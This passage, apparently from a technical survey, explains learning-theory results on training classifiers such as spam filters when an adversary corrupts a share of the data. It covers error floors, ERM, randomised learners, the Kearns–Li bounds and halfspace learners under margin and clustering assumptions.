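In the worst case, an adversary does more damage by choosing which examples to corrupt than by inventing their contents. The 20% attack only relabelled half of the invoices, so an adversary that can change nothing but labels can also carry it out. The deterministic floor for that adversary is therefore also 2η, well above the 11.1% for a malicious adversary that can write whatever it likes but cannot choose which examples it replaces. An adversary with neither power could do no lasting harm through ERM, as Diochnos's result on randomly selected examples showed.

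A randomised learner does better against this adversary than against nasty noise in general. The messages are still genuine, so the sample reflects the real mix of mail and the adversary cannot use the trick with the refund messages. The lowest error the learner can guarantee is η, the same as for a learner that knows the distribution from another source.

Label manipulation also distorts the company's own tests. Suppose the company tests its filter on held-back reports, and the adversary has relabelled half of the invoices there too. A filter that allows all invoices and one that blocks them all would each disagree with 10% of the reported labels, although one is perfect and the other has a true error of 20%. Blanc therefore distinguishes error measured against the corrupted labels from error measured against the true target. ERM already achieves the best possible value for the first, about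 η. Randomisation helps only with the second, which is the error used throughout the table.

### From six sevenths to one half

Researchers knew by 1999 that randomised hypotheses might beat the floor of η/(1 − η). As Blanc recounts, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can get its error below half that floor, and that a learner can approach this half if its sample is larger than the number of possible inputs. Such a learner memorises what it has seen and adds carefully chosen randomness. A filter that checks for 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, about 10³⁰, so no company will ever collect a large enough sample.

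With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached an error of six sevenths of the deterministic floor, or 9.5% at a manipulation rate of 10%. Their method required solving what they called a "challenging combinatorial problem", and nobody knew how to do that efficiently. They asked whether a moderate sample could be enough to reach half the floor, and thought the question hard.

Blanc answered this question in April 2026 with a learner that calls ERM repeatedly and randomises over majority votes. To come within a small margin of half the deterministic floor, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d divided by the square of the margin, so cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data. If a company accepts a target of 51% of the deterministic floor instead of 50%, the same cut takes only about ten times as much data, up to logarithmic factors.

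At a manipulation rate of 10%, the guaranteed error with a realistic sample thus falls from 9.5% to 5.6%. The same learner also attains the 15% for nasty noise, but Blanc proved that no single learner can attain both the 5.6% for malicious noise and the 10% for manipulated labels. ERM is optimal in all the deterministic rows, so a company that uses it doesn't need to know which adversary it faces. With randomised filters, the company has to choose between the best guarantee for malicious noise and the best one for manipulated labels, although the learner for malicious noise still guarantees an error of 15% against manipulated labels, compared with 20% for ERM.

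### Fixing the coin tosses in advance

A company may want its filter to treat identical messages the same way. It can make the filter deterministic by fixing the result of a coin toss for every possible message in advance, for example by computing a number from the text and blocking the message if the number is odd. Whether this filter keeps the advantage of randomisation depends on how the disputed mail is spread over distinct inputs.

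If all invoices look the same to the filter, there is only one coin, and the error is again 0 or 11.1%. If the disputed ninth of the mail instead consists of 10,000 different, equally common messages, about half of the coins will come out wrong, so the error is typically within 0.06 percentage points of 5.6% under either list. With k equally common messages, the typical deviation is 5.6 percentage points divided by the square root of k.

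This is why Blanc treats heavy inputs as the only obstacle to better deterministic rules. The word-list filter creates heavy inputs by merging different emails. If the company let the coin depend on the full text, most of these inputs would split into many light ones, but an invoice template that makes up a tenth of the mail would still be heavy.

Blanc adds that in practice one might as well memorise the labels of heavy inputs. In this attack, those labels can't be learned from the training data, where they are split evenly. But at most 100 inputs can each make up 1% or more of the mail, and a person could label that many by hand in an afternoon.

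### Additions with correct labels

Suppose now that the adversary sees the whole clean sample and then adds as many messages as it likes, but cannot give wrong labels or remove honest examples. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies this case.

The additions barely weaken the guarantee for ERM, because the rule it returns must still fit all the clean examples. With 90,000 clean messages and 10,000 additions, the calculation for word lists from the first section gives an error of at most 0.082%, compared with 0.074% for 100,000 clean messages. This limit falls towards zero as the clean sample grows, even if the additions far outnumber it. Larsen and colleagues show more generally that, with n clean examples, the expected error of ERM is at most of order d·log(n/d)/n, however many examples the adversary adds.

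The additions do harm learners that are better than ERM on clean data. The best possible expected error on n clean examples is of order d/n, without the logarithmic factor, which is about 7 in the example with word lists and 90,000 messages. Several known algorithms achieve this error by training ERM on different parts of the sample and letting the rules vote. The vote works because rules trained on separate parts are unlikely to be wrong on the same inputs. An adversary that sees the sample can choose additions that make them wrong on the same inputs, which brings back the logarithmic factor. If each rule trains on at least a tenth as many examples as the clean sample contains, 20 additions are enough to do this at any sample size.

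The *one-inclusion graph* algorithm does much worse. It treats a new message as a member of the sample whose label is missing, and its guarantee assumes that the new message could equally have been any member. An adversary violates this assumption by adding messages chosen after seeing the clean sample. Larsen and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension 1 in which the algorithm has an expected error of one quarter when given n clean examples and n correctly labelled additions. If the adversary must choose its additions without seeing the clean sample, the guarantee of order d/n holds again.

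No one knows whether some other learner can achieve d/n against the stronger adversary. Larsen and colleagues' bad cases don't rule it out, since a simple majority vote of all the rules in the class makes no errors in them. For tasks with two labels, such as spam filtering, the only open question is whether the logarithmic factor is necessary. With an unlimited number of labels, as when a system must name the sender of a message, more is unknown. For some learnable classes of that kind, the one-inclusion graph algorithm is the only known way to bring the error towards zero even on clean data, and no one knows whether any learner can do so once an adversary adds correctly labelled examples.

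## Choosing a learner that comes close to the floor

The floors assume unlimited data and computing time, which no company has. How close a company can come to them depends mostly on whether it can run ERM. If it can, it can approach the deterministic floor, and by running ERM repeatedly it can approach the lower floor for randomised filters. If it has only a fast learner designed for clean data, it can still make that learner tolerate some manipulation, but far less than ERM would.

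### A test that bad rules fail

Kearns and Li proved a guarantee for manipulation rates below ε/4 when the learner requests spam and legitimate messages separately. Their proof compares how often a bad rule and the target each disagree with the data.

Suppose a rule mislabels at least a share ε of the real spam. A request for spam returns an honest message with probability 1 − η, so the rule disagrees with at least a share (1 − η)ε of the spam stream, even if it agrees with every manipulated message. Since η is below ε/4, and so below one quarter, this share is more than 3ε/4. The target rule disagrees only with manipulated messages, which make up less than ε/4 of the stream. The learner can tell the two rules apart by accepting only rules that disagree with at most ε/2 of each stream.

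In a finite sample, a bad rule may pass this test by luck. By a standard tail bound, the probability of this in m examples is at most e^(−εm/24). With |H| rules in the class, the probability that any bad rule passes is at most |H|·e^(−εm/24), which falls to δ/2 once

m ≥ (24/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (2/δ)).

The same number of legitimate messages limits the other kind of error, so the total risk is at most δ. The target fails the test on a stream with probability at most e^(−εm/12), which is negligible at this sample size. The learner doesn't need to minimize disagreements exactly, because any rule that passes the test on both streams is good enough.

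For the word lists, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%, the bracket comes to 73.0 and the factor in front of it is 240. The company therefore needs about 17,500 messages from each stream, and the manipulation rate must be below 2.5%. On clean data, about 720 messages would give the same guarantee, because a single disagreement is enough to rule out a list. With manipulated data, the learner must estimate disagreement rates well enough to tell 7.5% from 2.5%.

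### The price of the last percentage point

At a manipulation rate of 2.5%, the deterministic floor is 2.6%, far below the 10% that this test guarantees. ERM can get closer with more data. A bad rule's disagreement rate exceeds the target's by at least

(1 − η)ε − η = (1 + ε)Δ,

where Δ is again the distance between the manipulation rate and the limit ε/(1 + ε). Near the limit, chance shifts each measured rate by about √(ε/m). The learner can see the gap only if this is smaller than Δ, which requires m to be larger than about ε/Δ². That is the first term of the lower bound ε/Δ² + d/Δ, which holds for every learner.

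ERM needs more than this. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that close to the limit it requires on the order of dε/Δ² examples. For a target error of 10% and a VC dimension of 100, the two formulas give these sizes, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Manipulation rate | Distance from the limit | Lower bound for any learner | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.09% | 1 percentage point | 11,000 | 100,000 |
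| 8.99% | 0.1 points | 200,000 | 10 million |
| 9.08% | 0.01 points | 11 million | 1 billion |

Some learners match the lower bound. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave efficient ones for two classes. In one, there are only d possible inputs and a rule may accept any combination of them. In the other, the inputs are points on a line and a rule accepts those that fall inside any of its intervals, of which it may have up to d. According to the abstract of an earlier conference version, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, for every class of large enough VC dimension, their algorithm outperforms ERM on some distributions.

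For most purposes, accepting a slightly larger error takes far less data. At a manipulation rate of 8.99%, raising the target error from 10% to 11% raises the Kearns–Li limit to 9.91% and cuts the number of examples ERM needs from 10 million to about 130,000.

### A condition for every possible target

ERM outputs a single deterministic rule, so it cannot guarantee an error rate below 11.1% when an adversary supplies a tenth of the messages. Blanc's learner comes close to 5.6%. It is based on a condition that it can check without knowing which messages are honest.

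If a particular list is the target, every message whose label contradicts it must have been manipulated. Blanc's learner looks for a randomised filter whose expected number of mistakes on messages whose labels match the list is at most half the number of messages whose labels contradict it. In the corresponding loss, each matching message adds 4p, where p is the probability that the filter contradicts the label, and each contradicting message subtracts 2. The filter meets the condition if the average loss is zero or less.

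The true target can differ from the given labels only on the 10,000 manipulated messages. A filter that meets the condition for the true target therefore makes at most 5,000 expected mistakes on the 90,000 honest messages, or 5.6%. Under nasty noise, the 10,000 removed messages can add another 10,000 mistakes, which brings the total to 15,000 in 100,000, the 15% floor.

Since the learner doesn't know the target, the filter must meet the condition for all 2¹⁰⁰ lists at once. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a filter exists if the learner can solve an easier problem, in which the target is drawn at random with odds the learner knows and, whatever the odds, the filter's average loss must be at most zero.

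Take one message, let v be the probability that the randomly drawn list marks it as spam, and let q be the probability that the filter does. If the message carries the label "spam", it adds 4v(1 − q) − 2(1 − v) to the average loss. If it carries the label "legitimate", it adds 4(1 − v)q − 2v. Neither amount is positive if

1 − (1 − v)/(2v) ≤ q ≤ v/(2(1 − v)).

Some q always satisfies both inequalities. When v is 60%, q may lie anywhere between 67% and 75%. When v is 51%, q must be almost exactly 52%, so the filter has to double a one-point margin over 50%.

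The obvious randomised filter draws one list according to the odds and follows it. It would mark this last message as spam with probability 51%, which is too little. Blanc proved that mixtures of rules from the class cannot in general reach the optimal error. Taking a majority vote of several randomly drawn lists moves the probability further from 50%, but five lists raise it only to 51.9%, while seven raise it to 52.2%, which is slightly too much. Blanc's filter takes the majority of seven lists with probability 16/19 and otherwise follows a single list. This gives 52.0%, and the same method stays within the permitted range for every v. The sample size remains proportional to d because the VC dimension of majorities of seven is at most a constant times that of the original class.

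It remains to find suitable odds. The learner starts with all the weight on one arbitrary list and repeats three steps:

1. Build the filter from the current odds.
2. Find the list with the highest loss. This is an ERM problem in which each message counts 1 + 2p times, so messages that the filter gets wrong count up to three times as much as the others.
3. Stop if that loss is small enough. Otherwise, in round t, move a share 2/(t + 2) of the weight to that list.

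In the invoice attack, suppose the learner starts with list A, so its filter allows every invoice. The 10,000 invoices labelled "spam" then count three times each, and ERM returns list B. Two thirds of the weight moves to list B, and the filter blocks invoices with probability 80%. List A then has the highest loss, and the next update lowers the probability to 20%. The next two updates give 69% and 31%, approaching 50%, the coin toss that was best in the earlier calculation.

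Blanc showed that this loop is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to minimise convex functions, and that the number of rounds is at most proportional to one over the margin. Ignoring constants, to come within one percentage point of 5.6% the company would need about 100 calls to ERM and, with a VC dimension of 100, about a million messages. So a company that can run ERM quickly can also run this learner.

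### Reusing a fast learner built for clean data

ERM is often hard to run quickly. On clean data, a very fast learner for word lists can list every word that never occurs in a legitimate message. But a single manipulated message that contains "lottery" and is labeled "legitimate" is enough to take "lottery" off the list.

Kearns and Li found a general way to protect such learners. Let s be the number of clean examples the learner needs to reach an error of ε/8 with probability one half. The company runs the learner many times, each time on s fresh examples. A run receives only honest examples with probability (1 − η)ˢ. If η is at most (ln s)/s, this probability is at least 1/s² (for s large enough), so after on the order of s² runs, at least one has very probably received only honest examples and produced a good filter. The company then tests all the filters on another sample and keeps the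 one with the fewest disagreements. The test works for the same reason as before, provided η is also at most ε/8.

For the word lists and a target error of 10%, s is about 5,600 and the tolerated rate is 0.15%. At that rate, about one run in 5,600 receives only honest messages. With 46,000 runs, the company has a 98% chance of getting at least one good filter, but the runs require about 260 million messages. Testing the 46,000 filters requires far fewer, because the test sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of filters.

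The method runs in time polynomial in s, as the theorem requires, but it is useless at high manipulation rates. If 10% of the messages are manipulated, the probability that a sample of 5,600 contains none of them is about e^(−590). A learner with a smaller s would tolerate a higher rate, but every learner needs at least on the order of d/ε clean examples, so the conversion cannot tolerate more than a rate of order (ε/d)·ln(d/ε). Unlike the limit of ε/(1 + ε), this limit shrinks as the class gets richer.

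### Why good word lists are hard to find

Could a faster algorithm close this gap? For word lists, Kearns and Li linked this question to *set cover*, a classic optimisation problem. Given several sets, each with a weight, the task is to choose sets that together contain every element and have the lowest possible total weight.

This becomes a filtering problem if each set is represented by a word, and each element by a spam message containing the words whose sets include it. A list of blocked words that catches all the spam then corresponds to a collection of sets that covers every element. In the legitimate stream, each word appears on its own with a frequency proportional to the weight of its set, so the share of that stream the list blocks is proportional to the total weight of the collection.

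The target is now the collection that catches all the spam while blocking the fewest legitimate messages, and the legitimate messages it blocks serve as the manipulated examples. Suppose a fast learner tolerates a manipulation rate of ε/r and always outputs a word list. If ε is small enough, missing even one spam message would exceed the permitted error, so the list must catch them all. The limit on the learner's error on legitimate messages restricts how many it blocks. Kearns and Li showed that running such a learner with smaller and smaller values of ε can find a collection that blocks at most 2r times the minimum number of legitimate messages.

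The greedy method for set cover, which repeatedly picks the set with the lowest weight per new element, comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. A fast learner that tolerated a manipulation rate much higher than ε divided by this logarithm could be used to beat the greedy method. Kearns and Li took this as evidence that no such learner exists, and complexity theorists have since proved that improving on the greedy method by more than a constant factor is NP-hard. This obstacle applies only to learners that output a word list, so a fast learner might still do better with another kind of filter.

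The greedy method is also useful for learning. Kearns and Li priced each word by how often it occurs in the legitimate stream, then kept adding the word with the lowest price per newly caught spam message until the list caught nearly all the spam. If the target contains at most k of n candidate words, this learner tolerates a rate of order

ε / (k · log((k log n)/ε)).

The total number of words, n, has little effect because it appears only inside two logarithms. A company that expects only a few informative words in a vocabulary of 10,000 does much better with this learner than with the general conversion.

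For every class, approximate ERM and learning with malicious noise are equally hard, up to constants. Kearns and Li showed that a fast algorithm whose number of disagreements, plus one, is within a factor r of the minimum gives a fast learner that tolerates a noise rate of ε/(8r). Conversely, a fast learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r and outputs rules from the class gives an algorithm that comes within a factor 2r of the minimum.

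Some classes are easy, such as filters that only count how many of the 100 words a message contains. There are 101 possible counts, and ERM takes the majority label for each. Kearns and Li proved that this tolerates a manipulation rate of at least ε/8 and needs at most a constant factor more data than the clean case.

### Weighted filters

The weighted filter from the first section is a *halfspace*, a rule that accepts all inputs on one side of a plane. Halfspaces are among the most studied classes in learning theory, and finding a fast learner that tolerates a rate proportional to ε took decades. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, traces the progress for planes that pass through the origin, where d is the number of dimensions:

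| Distribution of honest inputs | Year | Tolerated rate, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1988 | ε/d |
| Uniform on a sphere | 2005 | ε/d^(1/4) |
| Uniform on a sphere | 2009 | ε²/log(d/ε) |
| Isotropic log-concave | 2009 | ε³/log²(d/ε) |
| Isotropic log-concave | 2017 | ε |

A distribution is *log-concave* if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, which gives it a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. Gaussian distributions are an example. A distribution is *isotropic* if it has mean zero and unit variance in every direction.

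Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long obtained the last result. Their algorithm improves a halfspace over on the order of log(1/ε) phases. In each phase, it keeps only examples in a narrow band around the current plane, where the remaining uncertainty lies. It then weights each example between 0 and 1 so that the weighted data doesn't spread too far in any direction close to the current one. Honest examples in the band meet this condition without any weighting. Manipulated examples can pull the plane far off course only if they stretch the data in some direction, and the weights limit that stretching. Finally, the algorithm fits a new plane close to the old one by minimising the *hinge loss*, a convex function used in place of the number of mistakes because a computer can minimise it quickly. The next phase uses a band half as wide.

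The bands also explain why the tolerated rate is proportional to ε. The last band has a width of about ε and contains about that share of the honest data, but the adversary can place all its examples there. The manipulated share within the band is of order η/ε, so η must be a small fraction of ε to keep the honest examples in the majority. No other learner could tolerate more than a rate proportional to ε on such data. The argument with lists A and B also works for two halfspaces that disagree on a share ε of the inputs, if the adversary sends wrongly labelled inputs from the region where they disagree.

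Shen showed that the same algorithm needs only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The original analysis had required a number that grew with d³, which later work had reduced to d². Shen also extended the guarantee to nasty noise, provided the learner can draw a new sample in each phase, but left open whether a fast learner can match these guarantees from a single sample.

For a spam filter, the weak point is the assumption about the honest data. Most words don't occur in most messages, so word counts pile up at zero and look nothing like a log-concave distribution. The company would first have to convert its messages into better-behaved numbers, and the guarantee would hold only if the honest mail then had the required shape. (Under other assumptions about the data, some halfspace learners tolerate a constant rate of manipulation.)

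### When the adversary can also delete

ERM and Blanc's learner handle nasty noise without changes. Other efficient learners need the conversion by Blanc and colleagues. For efficient learners that must work for every distribution of honest data, this conversion makes malicious and nasty noise equivalent, apart from the increase in error given earlier.

The reason is that each replacement combines a deletion with an addition, and a malicious adversary can already make additions. If the adversary deletes half of the honest invoices, the remaining honest messages look like a fair sample from mail with fewer invoices, and a learner that works for every distribution must work for that mail too.

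A nasty adversary also sees the whole sample before it acts. Blanc and colleagues dealt with this by collecting a much larger sample and training on a random part of it, so the adversary cannot tailor its changes to the examples the learner will use. The required size grows with the fourth power of the original sample size. For 17,500 messages, the fourth power alone is about 10¹⁷, so the method is impractical, though it helps establish which problems can be solved in polynomial time.

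The equivalence means that Kearns and Li's conversion of fast learners also works for nasty noise. Before this, the only general guarantee was for noise rates well below 1/s, where a sample of s examples will probably contain no manipulated ones.

The argument about deletions fails for a learner designed for one fixed distribution, because such a learner may not work on mail with fewer invoices. The class that Blanc and colleagues built to show an arbitrarily large gap hides a codeword in the labels. The labels of some inputs reveal the bits of the codeword, with many inputs for each bit. The labels of all other inputs come from a pseudorandom function whose key depends on the codeword. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell this function from a random one.

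A malicious adversary can attack a bit by adding examples with the opposite label. But it cannot delete the honest examples, so the learner sees both labels and knows the bit is in dispute. The code lets the learner recover a short list of possible codewords even if many bits are missing. The learner then tests each candidate on the other labels.

A nasty adversary can flip a bit without leaving a contradiction because it can replace the honest examples. Every codeword contains only a few ones, so the adversary needs few changes to turn them all into zeros. All codewords then look the same, and an efficient learner can hardly do better than guessing. With unlimited time, ERM could still find a good rule by trying every key.

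Learners that ignore contradictions cannot use disputed bits in this way. Against them, a malicious adversary can imitate a replacement by adding two examples, one to cancel an honest example and one that is false, so their conversion halves the tolerated rate. Blanc and colleagues proved that this factor of two cannot be improved in general, assuming that one-way functions exist. They designed the class with the hidden codeword for this proof, and no one knows whether using contradictions as evidence helps for any natural class.

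## Extra assumptions that lift the limit without separate sources

None of the learners in the last section gets below the floor. A company that cannot sort its messages by origin has to change the problem to do better. The proof with lists A and B relied on a particular distribution of honest mail, and it required the learner to output a single filter using only the disputed data. The proof fails if honest mail has enough structure to exclude such distributions, if the company accepts a short list of filters, or if it can collect a few messages that it trusts.

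### Why a wide margin is not enough

The results about structure concern halfspaces. The company turns each message into a vector x of d numbers and writes its label y as +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate. It then looks for a weight vector w such that the sign of w·x gives the label. The true weight vector w* has length 1.

Clean data have a *margin* γ if y(w*·x) ≥ γ for every honest example, so that no honest message lies closer than γ to the true plane. A margin does not lift the limit by itself. For example, if every lottery message is the point (1, 0) and every invoice is the point (0, 1), the halfspaces with weights (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2 both mark lottery messages as spam but disagree about invoices. Every message is 0.71 away from the plane in both cases. These halfspaces can therefore take the place of lists A and B, and an adversary with 10% of the examples still forces an error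 of 11.1%.

Assuming that the honest inputs come from a single isotropic log-concave distribution is not enough either, because the manipulation rate that any learner can tolerate is still at most proportional to ε.

Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, proved that a margin and a condition of the log-concave kind are enough together. The honest inputs must come from a *mixture of log-concave distributions*, which means that they form k equally likely clusters. Each cluster is log-concave, has a variance of at most 1/d in every direction, and has its centre within a distance r of the origin. The theorem requires

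γ ≥ 16·ln(2/ε)/√d, r ≤ 2γ and k ≤ 64.

If the manipulation rate is at most 2⁻³², a polynomial-time learner then reaches an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. Unlike the Kearns–Li limit of ε/(1 + ε), this rate does not shrink as the company asks for a smaller error. The required margin grows, but only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so for mail with a given margin, the theorem still cannot guarantee an error below a certain level. Shen expects that a refined algorithm could remove the margin's dependence on ε.

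### No isolated mistakes

The link between the two conditions is a property that Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, called the dense pancake condition. For any weight vector w of length 1, the score of an example (x, y) is y(w·x). It is positive if w labels the example correctly, and its size is the example's distance from the plane. The *pancake* of width τ around an example contains all examples whose scores are within τ of that example's score. A pancake is ρ-dense if a random honest example falls into it with probability at least ρ. Data satisfy the (τ, ρ, β)-dense pancake condition if, for every such w, at least a fraction 1 − β of honest examples have a ρ-dense pancake of width τ.

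On such data, a halfspace can hardly mislabel one rare kind of message and still label everything else correctly by a wide margin. If w mislabels an invoice, the invoice has a score of zero or less. If the invoice's pancake is dense, at least a share ρ of honest mail has a score of at most τ, so w either mislabels those messages or labels them correctly by a margin of at most τ.

The two-point example violates this condition. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1)/√2 and the filter uses (1, −1)/√2. Invoices score −0.71 and lottery messages score 0.71, so a narrow pancake around an invoice contains only invoices, and its density is ε. The two-world argument depends on this isolation, because the adversary can match a share ε of the honest mail but not much more. When pancakes are dense, the adversary has to outweigh a share ρ of the honest mail, however small ε is.

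Narrow clusters provide the density. Each holds a share 1/k of the mail, so almost every message has many unmanipulated messages close to it in every direction.

The limit does not vanish under these assumptions, but the size of the smallest cluster takes the place of ε. If the mail has k equal clusters, one of them can consist of invoices, and an adversary that controls a share 1/(k + 1) of the examples can match it. With 64 clusters, this takes only 1.5% of the examples. At a manipulation rate of 10%, nine clusters are enough for the adversary to put one whole cluster in dispute. (Shen asks whether efficient learners could tolerate rates close to one half. With two clusters, the same calculation gives a limit of one third, so this would take further assumptions.)

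### Counting pulls

Talwar's learner is the standard support vector machine. It minimises the total hinge loss, the sum of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) over the examples, among weight vectors w of length at most 1/γ. Examples with y(w·x) above 1 have no influence. Every other example pulls w in the direction yx with a strength that does not depend on how far y(w·x) is below 1, and at the minimum these pulls cancel out.

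Suppose now that the learned filter mislabels an honest invoice, and that the invoice has a ρ-dense pancake of width γ/2. Let n be the number of examples, with all inputs of length at most 1. Talwar compares the pulls in the direction of the true weights:

1. Every honest example in the pancake has a score of at most γ/2. Because w is at most 1/γ long, y(w·x) is at most one half, so all of these examples pull.
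2. Each of them pulls towards the true weights with a strength of at least γ, because of the margin. Together they contribute at least γρ(1 − η)n.
3. No other honest example pulls away from the true weights.
4. The ηn manipulated examples can pull the other way with a total strength of at most ηn.

If γρ(1 − η) exceeds η, the pulls cannot cancel, so the filter must have labelled the invoice correctly. (If w has the maximum length, only the parts of the pulls at right angles to w need to cancel, and the same argument holds with 0.87γ in place of γ.) The filter can therefore be wrong only about messages without a dense pancake, so its error is at most β, which can be far smaller than η.

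Suppose, for example, that messages have 10,000 features and form two Gaussian clusters, one of spam and one of legitimate mail, with centres on opposite sides of the plane, each 0.3 away from it. If the standard deviation in each direction is 0.009, practically all mail has a margin of at least 0.2. For all but fewer than one message in a million, every pancake of width 0.1 around the message holds at least about half of the mail. The learner then tolerates a manipulation rate of about 8% with an error below one in a million. Without this structure, no deterministic filter could guarantee an error below 8.7% at the same rate.

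However, the tolerated rate is proportional to the margin, and margins are often small in high dimensions. Most random points from a Gaussian lie about 1/√d from the plane, where d is the number of features, so with 10,000 features that distance is about 0.01. With a margin a few times that size, the learner would tolerate a rate of about 1%.

An adversary that can change only labels is much easier to resist. Honest inputs point in many different directions, so their pulls largely cancel even if the adversary picks which ones to mislabel. Their total pull is only about ηn/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. Talwar proved that the learner tolerates a constant rate of such changes if the margin is a large enough multiple of 1/√d, with a further factor of ln(1/β) for an error of β. A malicious adversary does more damage by sending the same input every time, so that its pulls line up.

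### Taking weight off examples that line up

Pulls that line up leave a trace, because they stretch the data in one direction. Shen's learner looks for this stretching before it minimises the hinge loss:

1. It discards inputs that are much longer than honest ones are likely to be.
2. It gives each remaining example a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is twice an assumed upper limit on the manipulation rate. In every direction, the weighted average of the squared projections must be at most 2(1/d + r²).
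3. It minimises the hinge loss, with each example's loss multiplied by its weight.

The learner does not need to know which examples are honest. Suitable weights exist because giving weight 1 to every honest example and 0 to all others would meet the conditions in step 2. A linear program finds weights that meet them. Awasthi, Balcan and Long had used the same weighting inside each band of their halfspace learner, while Shen applies it once to the whole sample. Manipulated examples that resemble honest mail may keep their full weight, but their combined influence in any one direction is limited.

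After the weighting, the total pull of the manipulated examples is at most √(2(1/d + r²))·√ξ·n. This bound is at most of order γ√η·n, because 1/√d and r are both at most of order γ. The honest examples in a dense pancake have a pull of order γρn. The margin γ cancels when the two pulls are compared, so the learner succeeds if the density ρ is larger than some constant times √η. In Shen's proof, k clusters give a density of 1/(4k), so the learner tolerates a manipulation rate η of order 1/k², whatever the margin and target error.

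### The size of the constant

A manipulation rate of 2⁻³² is one example in 4.3 billion. At that rate, the Kearns–Li limit on error is also about one in 4.3 billion, so the theorem beats the limit only for target errors smaller than that. For a target error of 1%, ERM already tolerates a manipulation rate of almost 1%, and the advantage of Shen's learner is speed.

The other constants are just as restrictive. For a target error of 1%, every honest message's distance from the plane must be at least 85 times the largest standard deviation allowed for a cluster. With 100 features and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem requires about 840 billion messages, of which about 200 may be manipulated. Shen made little effort to optimise these constants, and the inequalities in the proof already allow a manipulation rate of 2⁻²⁸ with 64 clusters and 2⁻¹⁸ with two. But the method cannot tolerate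 a rate close to one half. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that an efficient learner's tolerance need not shrink with the target error. Talwar's learner gives far better numbers when the margin is wide.

One extension of this result covers *sparse* halfspaces, in which only s of the d weights are non-zero. For example, a filter may have 10,000 possible words of which only ten matter, so s = 10. In *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, Zeng and Shen (2026) reduced the number of examples needed from roughly d to roughly s², up to logarithmic factors. Their learner tolerates a malicious noise rate of 2⁻²⁸ under the same two assumptions. It limits the sum of the absolute weights to √s and checks for stretching only in directions that meet this limit. Finding the most stretched of these directions is NP-hard, so they solve a relaxed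 version of the problem. They also proved that any learner needs at least on the order of s·(ln(1/ε) + ln(d/s)) examples under these assumptions, even on clean data.

Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, allow nasty noise, which Shen's analysis could not handle because it requires the remaining honest examples to be a fair sample. Their learner sorts the messages into clusters, deletes every message whose label differs from the majority label in its cluster, and then minimises the hinge loss on the rest. With two labels, it tolerates a noise rate of 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.006%. At that rate, the general floor on error for deterministic filters under nasty noise is 0.012%, so the learner gets below the floor when the target error is smaller than 0.012%. For a target of 0.01%, the margin must be at least 87 standard deviations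 if the clusters are log-concave. If the company knows only that the clusters' variance is bounded, the margin must be more than 1,100 standard deviations.

### Smoothness does not help in the same way

Some plausible assumptions about clean data do not lift the limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression* (Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) studies a learner that must recover a smooth curve from n noisy measurements, up to q of which an adversary has changed. For example, the company might want to know how the amount of spam varies over the day.

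The learner is the *smoothing spline*, a classical method that picks the curve that minimizes the average squared distance from the measurements plus a penalty on how sharply the curve bends. If the share of measurements the adversary changes shrinks as n grows, smoothing can remove the effect of the changes, and the error goes to zero. As long as q grows no faster than n^0.4, the changes do not slow the fall in the average squared error. In simulations with the curve x·sin(x), the error fell about as fast as the theory predicts.

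If q is a constant share of n, however, no method can bring the error to zero for every smooth curve. The proof again uses two worlds, one where the true curve is zero everywhere and one where it differs from zero by an amount of order q/n, only on a short interval that contains about q of the measurements. The adversary overwrites the measurements there, so the learner cannot tell which curve is true.

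Smoothness still limits the damage. The interval has a length of about q/n and the squared gap is of order (q/n)², so this attack forces an average squared error of order (q/n)³, about 0.1% when a tenth of the measurements are false. The smoothing spline has a weaker guarantee, of order (q/n)^(4/3), and the best achievable order is not known. This differs from the halfspace result because all of the mail helps to determine a halfspace's weights, whereas a smooth curve can bend in one place without changing anywhere else. Honest measurements from the rest of the day therefore cannot show what happened in the disputed hour.

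### Can a company check the structure?

The company can look for clusters in unlabelled mail if the adversary has not tampered with it. The margin depends on the true labels, so the company needs some trusted labels to check it. Talwar points out that the proof requires dense pancakes only in the direction of the learned filter. The company can therefore train its filter, score a clean validation set, and count the messages that have few others with similar scores.

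But a company with a clean, labelled validation set can also count the filter's mistakes on it, which is a more direct test. With 1,000 messages, neither method can rule out a problem that affects fewer than about 0.3% of messages. The pancake count is more useful for diagnosis, because it identifies the isolated messages that an adversary would want to attack.

Small violations of the margin do limited harm. If a share *a* of honest mail lies too close to the plane, Talwar counts those messages as manipulated, which raises the effective manipulation rate to η + *a* and the guaranteed error to *a* + β. In the example with two Gaussian clusters, a company with a manipulation rate of 5% could tolerate margin violations in almost 3% of its honest mail. Shen's theorem allows at most one such message in 4.3 billion.

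Larger violations void the guarantee. ERM's 11.1% guarantee, which needs no assumption about the company's mail, doesn't apply either, because minimising the hinge loss is a different method. Talwar cites a proof that minimising any convex loss can fail badly without a margin, even if very few examples are wrong.

### A short list of answers

All of these methods need an honest majority. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked what a learner can still do when most of the data are manipulated. (This is Gregory Valiant, not the Leslie Valiant who introduced malicious noise.)

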